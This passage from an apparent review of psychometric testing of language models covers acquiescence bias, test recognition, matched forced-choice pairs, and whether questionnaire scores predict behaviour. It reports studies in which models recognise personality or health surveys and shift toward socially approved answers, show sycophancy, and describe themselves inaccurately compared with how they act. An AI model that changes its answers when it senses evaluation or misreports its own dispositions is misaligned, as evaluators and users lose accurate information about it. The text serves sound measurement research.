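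Repetition has the same weakness. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients from published cases and fill in a questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. In five of the models, the standard deviation across conversations was only 2 to 4% of the mean score. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same answer. Yet the models overshot the published scores, and more runs would only have estimated the inflated scores more precisely. The models did not simply favour high numbers, because their scores were close to the minimum when they played healthy people.

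The average also depends on which versions the researcher includes. Nobody has a complete list of valid prompts to sample fairly from. If three out of five instructions tell the model to match its description, the average will shift toward answers that fit the description. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging a persona's answers over all 625 prompts and comparing the result with real people's answers, but they have not yet tried it. This could show whether the average is accurate as well as stable.

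As with framings, an average across wordings and instructions can hide large differences. Researchers should therefore publish the spread alongside the average, and include the prompts so that others can see which versions produced the high and low scores.

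## Recognising the test and giving the approved answer

A model's score can be misleading even if the model reads every item carefully and favours neither end of the scale. The model may recognise a published questionnaire from its training data and know what each answer counts toward, and it may also give the answers that people approve of. Recognition can trigger approved answers, but either can occur alone. For example, a model may know the Big Five Inventory well and still answer it as an anxious patient would, or it may agree with "I am kind" on a questionnaire it has never seen.

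A bias toward agreement raises a model's ratings of both "I am kind" and "I am cruel", whereas giving the approved answer raises the first rating and lowers the second. Suppose a model would average 3.5 on the forward-keyed items of a kindness scale and 2.5 on the reversed ones, but giving the approved answers shifts each average by one point, to 4.5 and 1.5. The equations for balanced scales then give a trait level of 3 + (4.5 − 1.5)/2 = 4.5 and a bias of (4.5 + 1.5)/2 − 3 = 0. The true level was 3.5, so the whole extra point appears in the kindness score and none of it in the bias estimate.

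### More items, better scores

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) published the first clear demonstration in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores on all five traits changed with the batch size, which should make no difference to a trait.

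| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every change was in the approved direction. Salecha told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the favoured qualities are ones people would attribute to "a respectable person". Increasing the number of items per prompt from 1 to 10 had the same kind of effect in all eight models tested. The size of the effect ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations in Llama 2 to 1.06 in GPT-4, with Llama 3 at 0.98.

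Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising that they were being evaluated. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. But recognition alone does not determine the size of the shift. GPT-3.5 shifted by 0.48 standard deviations, more than Claude 3 Haiku (0.29) but less than Claude 3 Opus (0.62).

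A larger batch also makes the prompt longer and lets the model see its earlier answers as it writes the later ones. The researchers therefore told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and gave it a single item. This had about the same effect as showing it five items without naming the survey, so prompt length and earlier answers can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also reworded the items to test whether the shift depended on the exact published sentences or on acquiescence. Paraphrased items gave a similar shift, which rules out the first explanation. GPT-4's average shift was 0.81 points on the standard questionnaire, 0.76 when every item was forward-keyed and 0.38 when every item was reversed. The researchers conclude that acquiescence can't account for the whole effect. It may not account for the difference between the versions either. If it did, the shift on the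 standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have been between 0.38 and 0.76. The reversed items relied on negation, so they may have been harder for GPT-4 to answer.

The experiment does not show which score is correct. GPT-4's single-item scores were all within 0.64 points of the midpoint, but a model with nothing for the questionnaire to measure might also score near the midpoint.

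### What models know about the questionnaires

In their October 2025 study, Han and colleagues asked models to hit target scores. They also used four tasks to measure how well the same 21 models knew the Big Five Inventory, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad.

| Task | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Edit distance (0 is a perfect copy) | 1.92 | 1.34 |
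| Fill in the missing keyword of an item | Share correct | 41% | 79% |
| Name the trait that an item measures | F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Give the score that each answer option earns | Average error in points | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the real item, divided by the average item length. It is a poor measure of memory here because a long refusal scores worse than a wrong guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a distance of 8.51, largely because it declined to reproduce the items, but it filled in 64% of the missing keywords.

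The Big Five Inventory and the PVQ-40 showed the strongest contamination. Han and colleagues suggest that these two are more widely available online and more common in research on language models.

The near-perfect results on naming traits are weak evidence of memory because, as with the target scores, a model could succeed just by understanding the item. Newly written items would have provided a baseline, because if models sorted those equally well, the score would reflect comprehension. The results on missing keywords are better evidence of memory, though a model can guess some of the words from the rest of the sentence.

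The distinction may matter little for approval, because a model can pick the better-looking answer to "Worry about things" without having memorised the item. Memorisation also supplies information about the scoring and published profiles, which models may or may not use without being asked.

### A recognised test with an unhealthy score

A model that recognises an anxiety questionnaire may still report some anxiety, even though the approved answer is to report none. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) found that scores fell with recognition, but not to a healthy level. O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to answer as "a random member of the public", either one item per call or with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, 100 times each. The tests were the GAD-7 for anxiety, the PHQ-9 for depression, the AUDIT for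 alcohol use and a lifestyle questionnaire. On the first three, higher scores mean worse health.

| Model | GAD-7, single items | GAD-7, whole | PHQ-9, single items | PHQ-9, whole | AUDIT, single items | AUDIT, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
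| o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 |

Including the lifestyle questionnaire, scores moved significantly toward the approved answers in 14 of the 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini, however, reported more drinking when it saw the whole AUDIT. People in German population studies average about 3 on both the GAD-7 and the PHQ-9, so even the improved scores correspond to noticeably poor mental health.

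O'Malley did not ask the models whether they recognised the questionnaires, and acknowledges that the design can't separate recognition from the effects of a longer prompt. A model might also pick a middling option when given a question without context. On the GAD-7, the single-item answers averaged 1.9 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, so part of the fall in scores could come from context correcting an arbitrary answer. That explanation doesn't fit the AUDIT, where the GPT-4o models started near the bottom of the scale. O'Malley proposes placing each item among neutral filler items, which would keep the prompt length constant while hiding the test.

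A model that recognises a test can identify what an answer means, but the rest of the prompt affects which answer suits the situation. For example, a member of the public filling in an anxiety screen may well have some anxiety. In the therapy sessions described earlier, models named the GAD-7 every time, including when they had scored 13 as clients. A high distress score therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test. A model could also score low without recognising it, by answering as a calm respondent would.

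### Favourable self-portraits in newer models

The pattern persists in later models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* measured GPT-5 with the Big Five Inventory 20 times. GPT-5's average conscientiousness score was 4.69, compared with 3.55 for people, a gap of about 1.6 human standard deviations. It also scored higher than the average person on agreeableness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. But its extraversion score was about average at 3.10, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 3.78. GPT-5's profile resembles a composed, diligent assistant more than someone with every quality that people admire.

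Körner, Osterholz and Egloff found a similar profile in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026 and summarised in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*. They asked seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5, to describe themselves in German through rating scales and open questions. They questioned each model ten times and compared the answers with those of 70 people. The models described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

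Social desirability is one explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out several others. A chatbot trained to be patient has some grounds for calling itself patient, so its self-description may be partly accurate. If the questionnaires had few reversed items, a tendency to agree could have raised some of the scores. The models may also have been imitating the way people describe themselves, in which case a flattering score reflects how the model represents a person filling in a questionnaire. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models' Representations*, a conference abstract by Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn (2026), reports that models reproduce and exaggerate the human habit of self-enhancement.

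Human raters who read the open answers scored the models higher than the human respondents on every trait, especially emotional stability, so the models' favourable portrait does not depend on number scales. But a model that gives approved ratings can also write approved prose. People flatter themselves on questionnaires too, so the gap between the models' scores and theirs measures at most how much more the models do so.

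In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning shifted the scores toward the approved traits, which is evidence that it is a source of the favourable answers. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. A single tendency to give approved answers would produce such correlations, because it moves every trait toward its approved end. A shared bias toward one end of the response scale could also produce them if most items are forward-keyed.

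### One item at a time or the whole questionnaire

Giving each item in a fresh conversation stops the other items from revealing the test, but models can usually tell from a single item which trait it concerns. O'Malley's single-item scores were also further from those of real people than the whole-questionnaire scores were, so a researcher simulating the public would have got less accurate results by isolating the items.

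Showing the items together creates a different problem, because earlier questions and answers can affect later ones. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 personality items, either each in a separate conversation or all in one that kept the earlier questions and answers. They counted how often a model gave an item the same score in three runs. When they reworded the answer options between runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same score for 12% of the items in separate conversations and for 70% with a shared history. The shared history also shifted the trait scores, most of all in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

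Sandhan and colleagues consider the shared history more realistic because users talk to chatbots in long conversations. Few of those conversations consist of personality items, though. If a model keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones, giving approved answers to the first few items could also lead it to give them to the rest.

Items can also be given in batches. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes giving its 68 items in one call, in three calls grouped by questionnaire, or in twelve calls grouped by subscale. Grouping by subscale shortens each prompt but puts all the items on one trait together, which may make the trait easier to spot. Small batches that mix items from different traits would avoid that.

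Human norms come from people who saw the whole questionnaire, so a researcher comparing a model with those norms has a reason to show it the whole questionnaire too. A researcher who wants to limit the influence of one answer on the next should present the items separately. Running both versions takes little extra work, and the difference in scores shows how much they depend on the presentation.

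### Writing new items

New items can't be in the training data until someone publishes them. Contreras combined this control with another by giving each of 300 items written for language models in a fresh conversation. The items described habits ("I tend to" rather than "I feel") and avoided self-deprecating wording. No correlation with Big Five Inventory traits remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the models weren't simply repeating a familiar profile.

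Yet a broad "good assistant" factor still appeared. Contreras had written items for 12 kinds of behaviour, and this factor included items from 11 of them. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models a coherent description of themselves as helpful assistants. New wording stops a model from relying on memorised answers, but the model can still recognise the approved answer to a sentence it has never seen.

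The new items also included short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on these scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same behaviour (average correlation −0.07). A tendency to give approved answers could affect the two formats differently, but so could many other things, and the result gives no reason to trust one ranking more than the other.

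### Choosing between equally approved statements

Forced choice addresses approval more directly. The respondent sees two statements and says which is more accurate. If the statements are equally flattering, wanting to look good gives no reason to prefer either. Write the pull toward a statement as t + cs, where t comes from the trait, s is the statement's desirability and c is how strongly the respondent favours approved answers. The preference for statement 2 over statement 1 is then

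(t₂ − t₁) + c(s₂ − s₁)

and the second term vanishes when s₁ = s₂, however large c is.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that Li and colleagues (2025) found forced choice less sensitive than rating scales to the randomness setting, and better for telling models apart. But unless the statements are matched for how desirable they sound, a model can still choose the more flattering one.

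Okada and colleagues built a version that pairs statements of similar desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each of 98 personality statements was in an adult, from 1 to 9, over 30 rounds. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements, each covering two different traits, with an average desirability gap of 0.03 points and a maximum of 0.18. One pair matches "Accept people as they are" with "Enjoy hearing new ideas", both rated 8.75. Another matches "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). Respondents marked which statement in each pair they preferred, and how strongly, on a seven-point scale.

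Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people whose descriptions specified all five traits. They answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a really good impression, using both the pairs and ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements. For each model and trait, the researchers calculated

d = average shift ÷ standard deviation of the shifts

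across the 50 people, counting shifts toward the approved end as positive. On the rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly. On the matched pairs, only 4 did, although some models still showed sizeable effects.

#### What the format leaves out

Scoring the pairs is harder than scoring ratings. If each choice gave a point to one trait, every respondent would have the same total, and nobody could be high on all five. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates trait levels from the pattern of answers. The estimates still matched the described personalities less well than the rating-scale scores did, although most correlations were 0.50 or above. The pairs provided only 30 answers, compared with 60 ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

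Another part follows from the matching itself. In all 30 pairs, the statements point either to the approved ends of their traits or to the disapproved ends. A respondent who is equally admirable on all five traits would find both statements in a flattering pair accurate, and one who is equally deplorable on all five would find neither accurate, so both respondents would choose the middle of the scale. If the statements are equally good indicators of their traits, the format can't tell these two respondents apart.

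An instruction to make a good impression pushes every trait toward its approved end, and matched pairs are least able to detect that kind of change. The small shifts therefore don't show that the models stopped presenting themselves favourably. The format is useful for testing whether a model is more agreeable than orderly. But if a developer has made a model kind, calm and diligent all at once, matched pairs may hide that success along with any exaggeration.

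The trial also tested an explicit request to look good. The same comparison could measure how far models drift toward approved answers without such a request, but it would need a different baseline, because the models in this trial gave their "honest" answers by following a description.

### Correcting for desirability afterwards

A researcher who already has ordinary ratings can try to remove approval statistically. This means adding each item's desirability to the equation for an answer on a 1 to 5 scale:

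x = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + c(s − 5) + noise

The keying k, the trait θ and the directional bias b are defined as before. The last term before the noise is the effect of approval, and 5 is the neutral point of the desirability scale. A regression could estimate θ, b and c together if k and s varied independently.

For the 12 agreeableness statements in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, the desirability ratings correlate at 0.96 with the keying. All seven forward-keyed statements have ratings above 6.6, and all five reversed ones have ratings below 3.3. The regression can therefore separate approval-seeking from agreeableness only through small differences within each group, such as that between "Am easy to satisfy" (6.63) and "Respect others" (9.00). A model that agrees more with "Respect others" may be seeking approval, or it may be more respectful than it is easy to satisfy.

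The ratings also describe what people value in an adult, which may not be what developers and users value in an assistant. "Suspect hidden motives in others" has a low rating of 2.57, but some suspicion is useful in a model that screens messages for fraud. Researchers would need separate ratings for the role in which the model answers.

Items avoid some of these difficulties when neither answer earns much more approval than the other. "Don't talk a lot" has a rating of 4.98 and "Keep in the background" 4.70, so a model gains little approval by agreeing or disagreeing with either. Researchers can measure extraversion partly with such statements, but they are much harder to write for kindness or honesty.

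## Whether the scores predict behaviour

Rewording, reversal and matched pairs all compare a model's answers with each other, so a model that describes itself consistently passes these checks however it behaves elsewhere. Suppose post-training has taught a model to call itself careful with money. It will agree with "I avoid financial risks", agree with a paraphrase and disagree with "I like to gamble", but these answers don't show what it would do with a user's savings.

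Psychologists can draw on long follow-up studies of people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that Big Five scores predict mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. Nobody has a comparable record for language models, so researchers have to test directly whether a model's scores predict its behaviour.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers should choose the tasks, and state which score should predict which behaviour, before they see any results. Five traits and 20 tasks give 100 correlations, and about five of those will look significant by chance.

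The task prompt also has to be independent of the questionnaire, so it should not include the character description used with the questionnaire or the model's questionnaire answers.

Free-text answers have to be scored, and a model used as the judge may have learned the same idea of a good assistant that shaped the respondent's self-description. This is less of a problem with human raters and simple measures such as word count.

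Noise limits how strong a link can look. If reliability is the share of the differences in a measure that is not noise, then

largest observable correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, the highest correlation that could be observed is √(0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.62. A correlation of 0.30 would then be about half the maximum.

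A model's broad trait scores should not be expected to correlate strongly with a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, these correlations rarely exceed 0.20, while stated intentions about the behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47.

### Prejudice, morality and impulsiveness

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each test with a task users might actually give a model.

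- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large US cities. The users' profiles differed only in race, and a model counted as biased if it sent white users to better-off areas.
- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld values such as care or authority.

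The test scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = 0.47). But the scores did not predict behaviour on the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of stereotyped wording that can count against women in hiring.

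Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not. If so, a low score would measure how well the model recognises a sensitive statement.

One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.5 to be statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong positive link between scores and behaviour than for a negative one, and the correlation of 0.47 between the tests is also uncertain. Each test also had only one matching task.

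*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched items and tasks more closely. The researchers rewrote 155 questionnaire statements to be about giving advice, then used a language model to write dilemmas in which one action fits the statement and another contradicts it. After human checks, 2,262 dilemmas remained. Twenty-five models rated the statements and gave free-text advice on the dilemmas, and a judge model recorded which action they recommended.

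All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to impulsive advice in half of the cases. The comparison also used only dilemmas that divided people, so the impulsive action was often a reasonable choice. Ranking the models against each other avoids both problems, but models with higher impulsiveness ratings still did not reliably give more impulsive advice.

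### Replies to everyday requests

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song and colleagues compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the replies the models favoured. The replies came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real requests with five possible replies each. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their questionnaire scores for that value or trait.

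The researchers calculated how probable each ready-made reply was for a model, rather than having the model write its own. They then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the matching replies. The table gives the average rank correlations between profiles.

| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
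| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A ranking of five traits is very noisy, and the figures for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, so only the averages provide much evidence.

The gap is more convincing because the two methods agree in people. People's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even when the researchers linked replies to traits using only other people's data.

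The consistency between items for the same trait also disappeared outside the questionnaire. The trait or value behind an item explained about half of the variation in a model's answers on the two long questionnaires, but no more than chance would in its replies. The models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured but almost never what a reply expressed, so recognition may account for much of the consistency of their questionnaire answers. Average agreement between answers and replies rose with the reworded, less obvious items described earlier.

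Personas also affected the questionnaire scores differently from the replies. When the models answered as, say, an older or a left-wing person, their scores on the long values questionnaire shifted in much the same way as real groups differ. The average similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The average for the replies was −0.03.

The probability a model assigns to a reply it didn't write is an imperfect measure of how it behaves. Longer replies get lower probabilities whatever they express, although the gap remained after a correction for length. The ready-made replies were plausible. The most probable of the five typically ranked fourth out of 15 when compared with ten replies the model had written itself.

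### The questionnaire written for models

These studies all started from human questionnaires, so they might only show that human traits are the wrong categories for models. Contreras avoided this problem by building a questionnaire from models' own habits. After 25 models had answered every item 30 times, 100 of the 240 direct statements fell into five groups whose answers rose and fell together: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

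The groups were almost identical in the two halves of the data, and mostly remained when Contreras removed one developer's models at a time. However, the five groups leave out much of what is in the answers. They scored only 0.65 on a standard index of how well they explain all the answers, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected five replies from every model to each of 20 casual user requests, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three judge models each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models, with the reliability of the human ratings in the last column.

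| Scale | Self-description and people | Self-description and judge models | People and judge models | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Given the noise in the ratings, correlations between self-description and human ratings could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, but they averaged 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Guardedness is the most informative case, because people could see clear differences in how cautious the models were. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded than average.

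Verbosity scores predicted behaviour best, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models' ratings of their own wordiness correlated only weakly with the number of words they wrote (r = 0.12). The scale also kept few reversed items, so a tendency to agree with statements could have affected the scores.

For responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlate at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings, so a researcher who used only judge models might call the scale valid. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. The judges and the respondents may reflect the same picture of a helpful assistant, but the evidence is a single test with p = 0.04, uncorrected for the number of scales.

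Contreras registered the study in advance but assigned the requests to scales after finding the five groups. Each scale had only four requests of its own, and detecting a true correlation of 0.40 on one scale would take about 50 models. The data can therefore rule out a moderate link on average, but not on every scale.

### When stated intentions match behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues looked for conditions in which questionnaire scores are linked to behaviour. Their June 2026 study gave 11 models four tasks: a card game with a rising risk of loss, a conformity test for sycophancy, an honesty test based on stated confidence, and a word-association test for implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered either Big Five items or items about the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game.

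Each model's correlations are calculated across about 54 conditions, which differed in randomness setting, seed, system prompt and the strategy the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. In the table, "repeats" is the correlation between a model's results in the two kinds of session.

| Task | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Self-description repeats | Behaviour repeats |
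|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the specific items averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, well within the human range, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Only the questionnaire changed, so this is good evidence that specific items help predict behaviour.

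Part of the link between scores and behaviour came from the prompt. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked a model to evaluate a strategy, the model tended to adopt it, which changed its stated intention, its behaviour or both. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questionnaire was given in a separate conversation. The sycophantic behaviour was not consistent between the two settings, so no questionnaire could have predicted it.

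If the "repeats" columns are taken as rough reliabilities, the noise formula gives a limit of √(0.81 × 0.45), or 0.60, for honesty and 0.31 for the card game. The honesty link of 0.53 is therefore nearly as strong as it could be. But even separate conversations shared a system prompt whose wording varied between conditions, so the wording could have affected both measures.

On the implicit bias task, models showed more bias when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid it. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal because people can show a similar one, and they left the task out of the average of 0.40. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

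The correlation also varied widely between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at about 0.65 each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even in a shared conversation. Personas made self-descriptions more varied and more stable, but did not create a link with behaviour in any other model that had lacked one.

### Why studies reach different conclusions

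According to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García and colleagues covered 18 models in the published version of their study and found that the questionnaire profiles of the larger instruction-tuned ones predicted their behaviour. As noted earlier, the same trait descriptions shaped both the questionnaire answers and the social media posts. The finding is still useful to a company that gives its chatbot a written character, because the chatbot's questionnaire answers under that description can help predict how it will write in character.

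Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also report predictive validity for four older models. They gave the models a survey about product recommendations on Amazon and tested whether ratings of usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy, which was measured by other items in the same survey. The method started with a random answer to a random question, then had the model answer each further question with all the earlier questions and answers in view. The result shows that a model can continue a set of answers coherently, but the study did not measure purchases.

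The main studies differ in several respects at once.

| Study | What questionnaire and behaviour shared | Items | What scored the behaviour | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | A description of the traits | General | Software | Strong |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | A conversation | Specific | Task results | Moderate on average, without the bias task |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | A system prompt | Specific | Task results | Clearly positive for honesty only |
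| Contreras | No role or conversation | Habits of models | People | Near zero on average |
| Jung and colleagues | No role or conversation | Opinions and values | Word counts, recommendations, a judge model | Negative or weak |
| Song and colleagues | No role or conversation | General | Probability of fixed replies | Weak |

Links between scores and behaviour tend to be stronger when there is shared text, and the switch to separate conversations gives direct evidence that shared text matters, at least for sycophancy. Specific items alone do not ensure a strong link, as the items on models' own habits show.

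The studies also correlate different things. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether conditions that raise a model's score also change its behaviour, while Contreras and Jung and colleagues asked whether models with higher scores behave differently from other models. Someone choosing between two models needs the second kind of evidence, which a strong result of the first kind does not provide.

### Behavioural tasks have artefacts too

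A defender of questionnaires can object that the tasks may be at fault. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give good grounds for this objection. They had models choose between two investments with stated returns and risks, then swapped the order of the options. In seven open models, they counted how often the model picked the same position both times, which means that position decided the choice.

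The position of the options never changed the model's choice in 1,260 pairs where one investment was better in every respect. It changed the choice in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two options were about equally attractive. Position therefore matters most in close choices, which are also the ones that reveal a preference. Asking four of the models to reason first made the position effect larger in all four and reversed its direction in one.

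The wording of the task also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion was about 60 times as large with the ordinary prompt as with a compact version of the same choices, but Gemma 4 31B's estimates hardly changed.

Position had smaller effects in other tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), where models compared two people trying to persuade someone, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people choosing songs from a list favoured early positions far more than most models did. *CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced the order of ten options and found a negligible relation between position and choice, but that result pools 17 models, so opposite preferences could have cancelled out.

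Position bias can hide a real correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour or create a false one. If the bias varies from task to task, it adds noise and weakens the correlation. If the risky answer comes last in both the questionnaire and the task, a model that favours the last option will appear risk-seeking in both, and the scores will agree because of the bias. Risk tasks should therefore vary which label marks the risky option, as Meyer and colleagues recommend, for the same reason that questionnaires need reversed items.

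These artefacts can't explain every case where scores fail to predict behaviour. Contreras's requests had no options to choose from, and ratings of the models' behaviour by people and by judge models largely agreed.

### What a missing link says about dispositions

If a score does not predict a behaviour in a given setting, it should not be used to forecast that behaviour there, but this does not show that the model lacks a disposition. The ratings of guardedness suggest that models can differ consistently in how they act while describing themselves inaccurately.

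In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added a direction to the internal activity of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two risk games. They changed the activity in the same way for both, so different prompts could not fully explain any gap between the questionnaire answers and the choices in the games.

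Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taker or of a personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the model's choices in the games in none. Directions built from the model's own choices changed its choices in the games in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Instructions to take risks seemed to affect both, but only 32% of their effect on the games remained after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities. Combining directions could make a model report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the reverse.

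In these small models, then, self-description and behaviour depend on largely separate internal directions. But the directions built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. The models may have a separate habit for each task rather than a general appetite for risk that a questionnaire could measure. Human risk-taking also varies between areas of life, so the models would differ from people in degree.

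The correlation between scores and behaviour can be zero even when every self-description is true. Like Cronbach's alpha, a correlation depends on differences between models, and there would be none if 25 models were equally honest and all said so. To test whether a self-description is true, researchers have to compare what each model says about a specific behaviour with how often the model does it. The item "I correct users who state something false" allows this comparison because people can count the corrections.

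## A full design for giving a questionnaire to a model

Suppose a bank wants to know whether the model behind its assistant is careful with customers' money. A questionnaire can show only whether the model describes itself as careful. Even for that, the bank needs several controls, because each catches a different error. The procedure below combines them.

### The procedure in order

1. Write down the claim and the framing it concerns. Here the claim is that the model describes itself as cautious when it works under the bank's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Lin advises naming the trait after the behaviour, such as "self-described caution with money". A label like "conscientiousness" would suggest that the model has the same trait as a person.

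2. Write a balanced scale of 20 items in ten opposed pairs. One pair could be "I point out the risks before I suggest an investment" and "I play down the risks when an investment looks promising". Allow "does not apply" as an answer. Old items need care too. In the therapy study, Khadangi and colleagues changed phrases such as "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". This makes the item answerable, but human norms may no longer fit it.

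3. Prepare four paraphrases of each item (one can be the original), three instructions and two option orders. In one order 1 means "strongly disagree", and in the other it means "strongly agree", so each answer changes both its number and its position.

4. Start a fresh conversation for every call. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, symptom scores rose in four of five models during nine neutral exchanges. Record the model version and its settings as well. ChatGPT's worry score in the therapy study was 80 with extended thinking and 47 in the standard mode, with one item per message both times.

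5. Add consistency checks. Send 48 randomly chosen prompts a second time in each framing, and compare the answers within each opposed pair. Lin warns that some research software stores replies and returns them when it receives the same prompt again, which would make the repeats look perfect. Switch that off.

6. Run the whole set under three framings: the bank's system prompt, a neutral prompt that names the model as respondent and gives it no job, and a prompt that asks it to answer as an assistant that gambles with customers' money.

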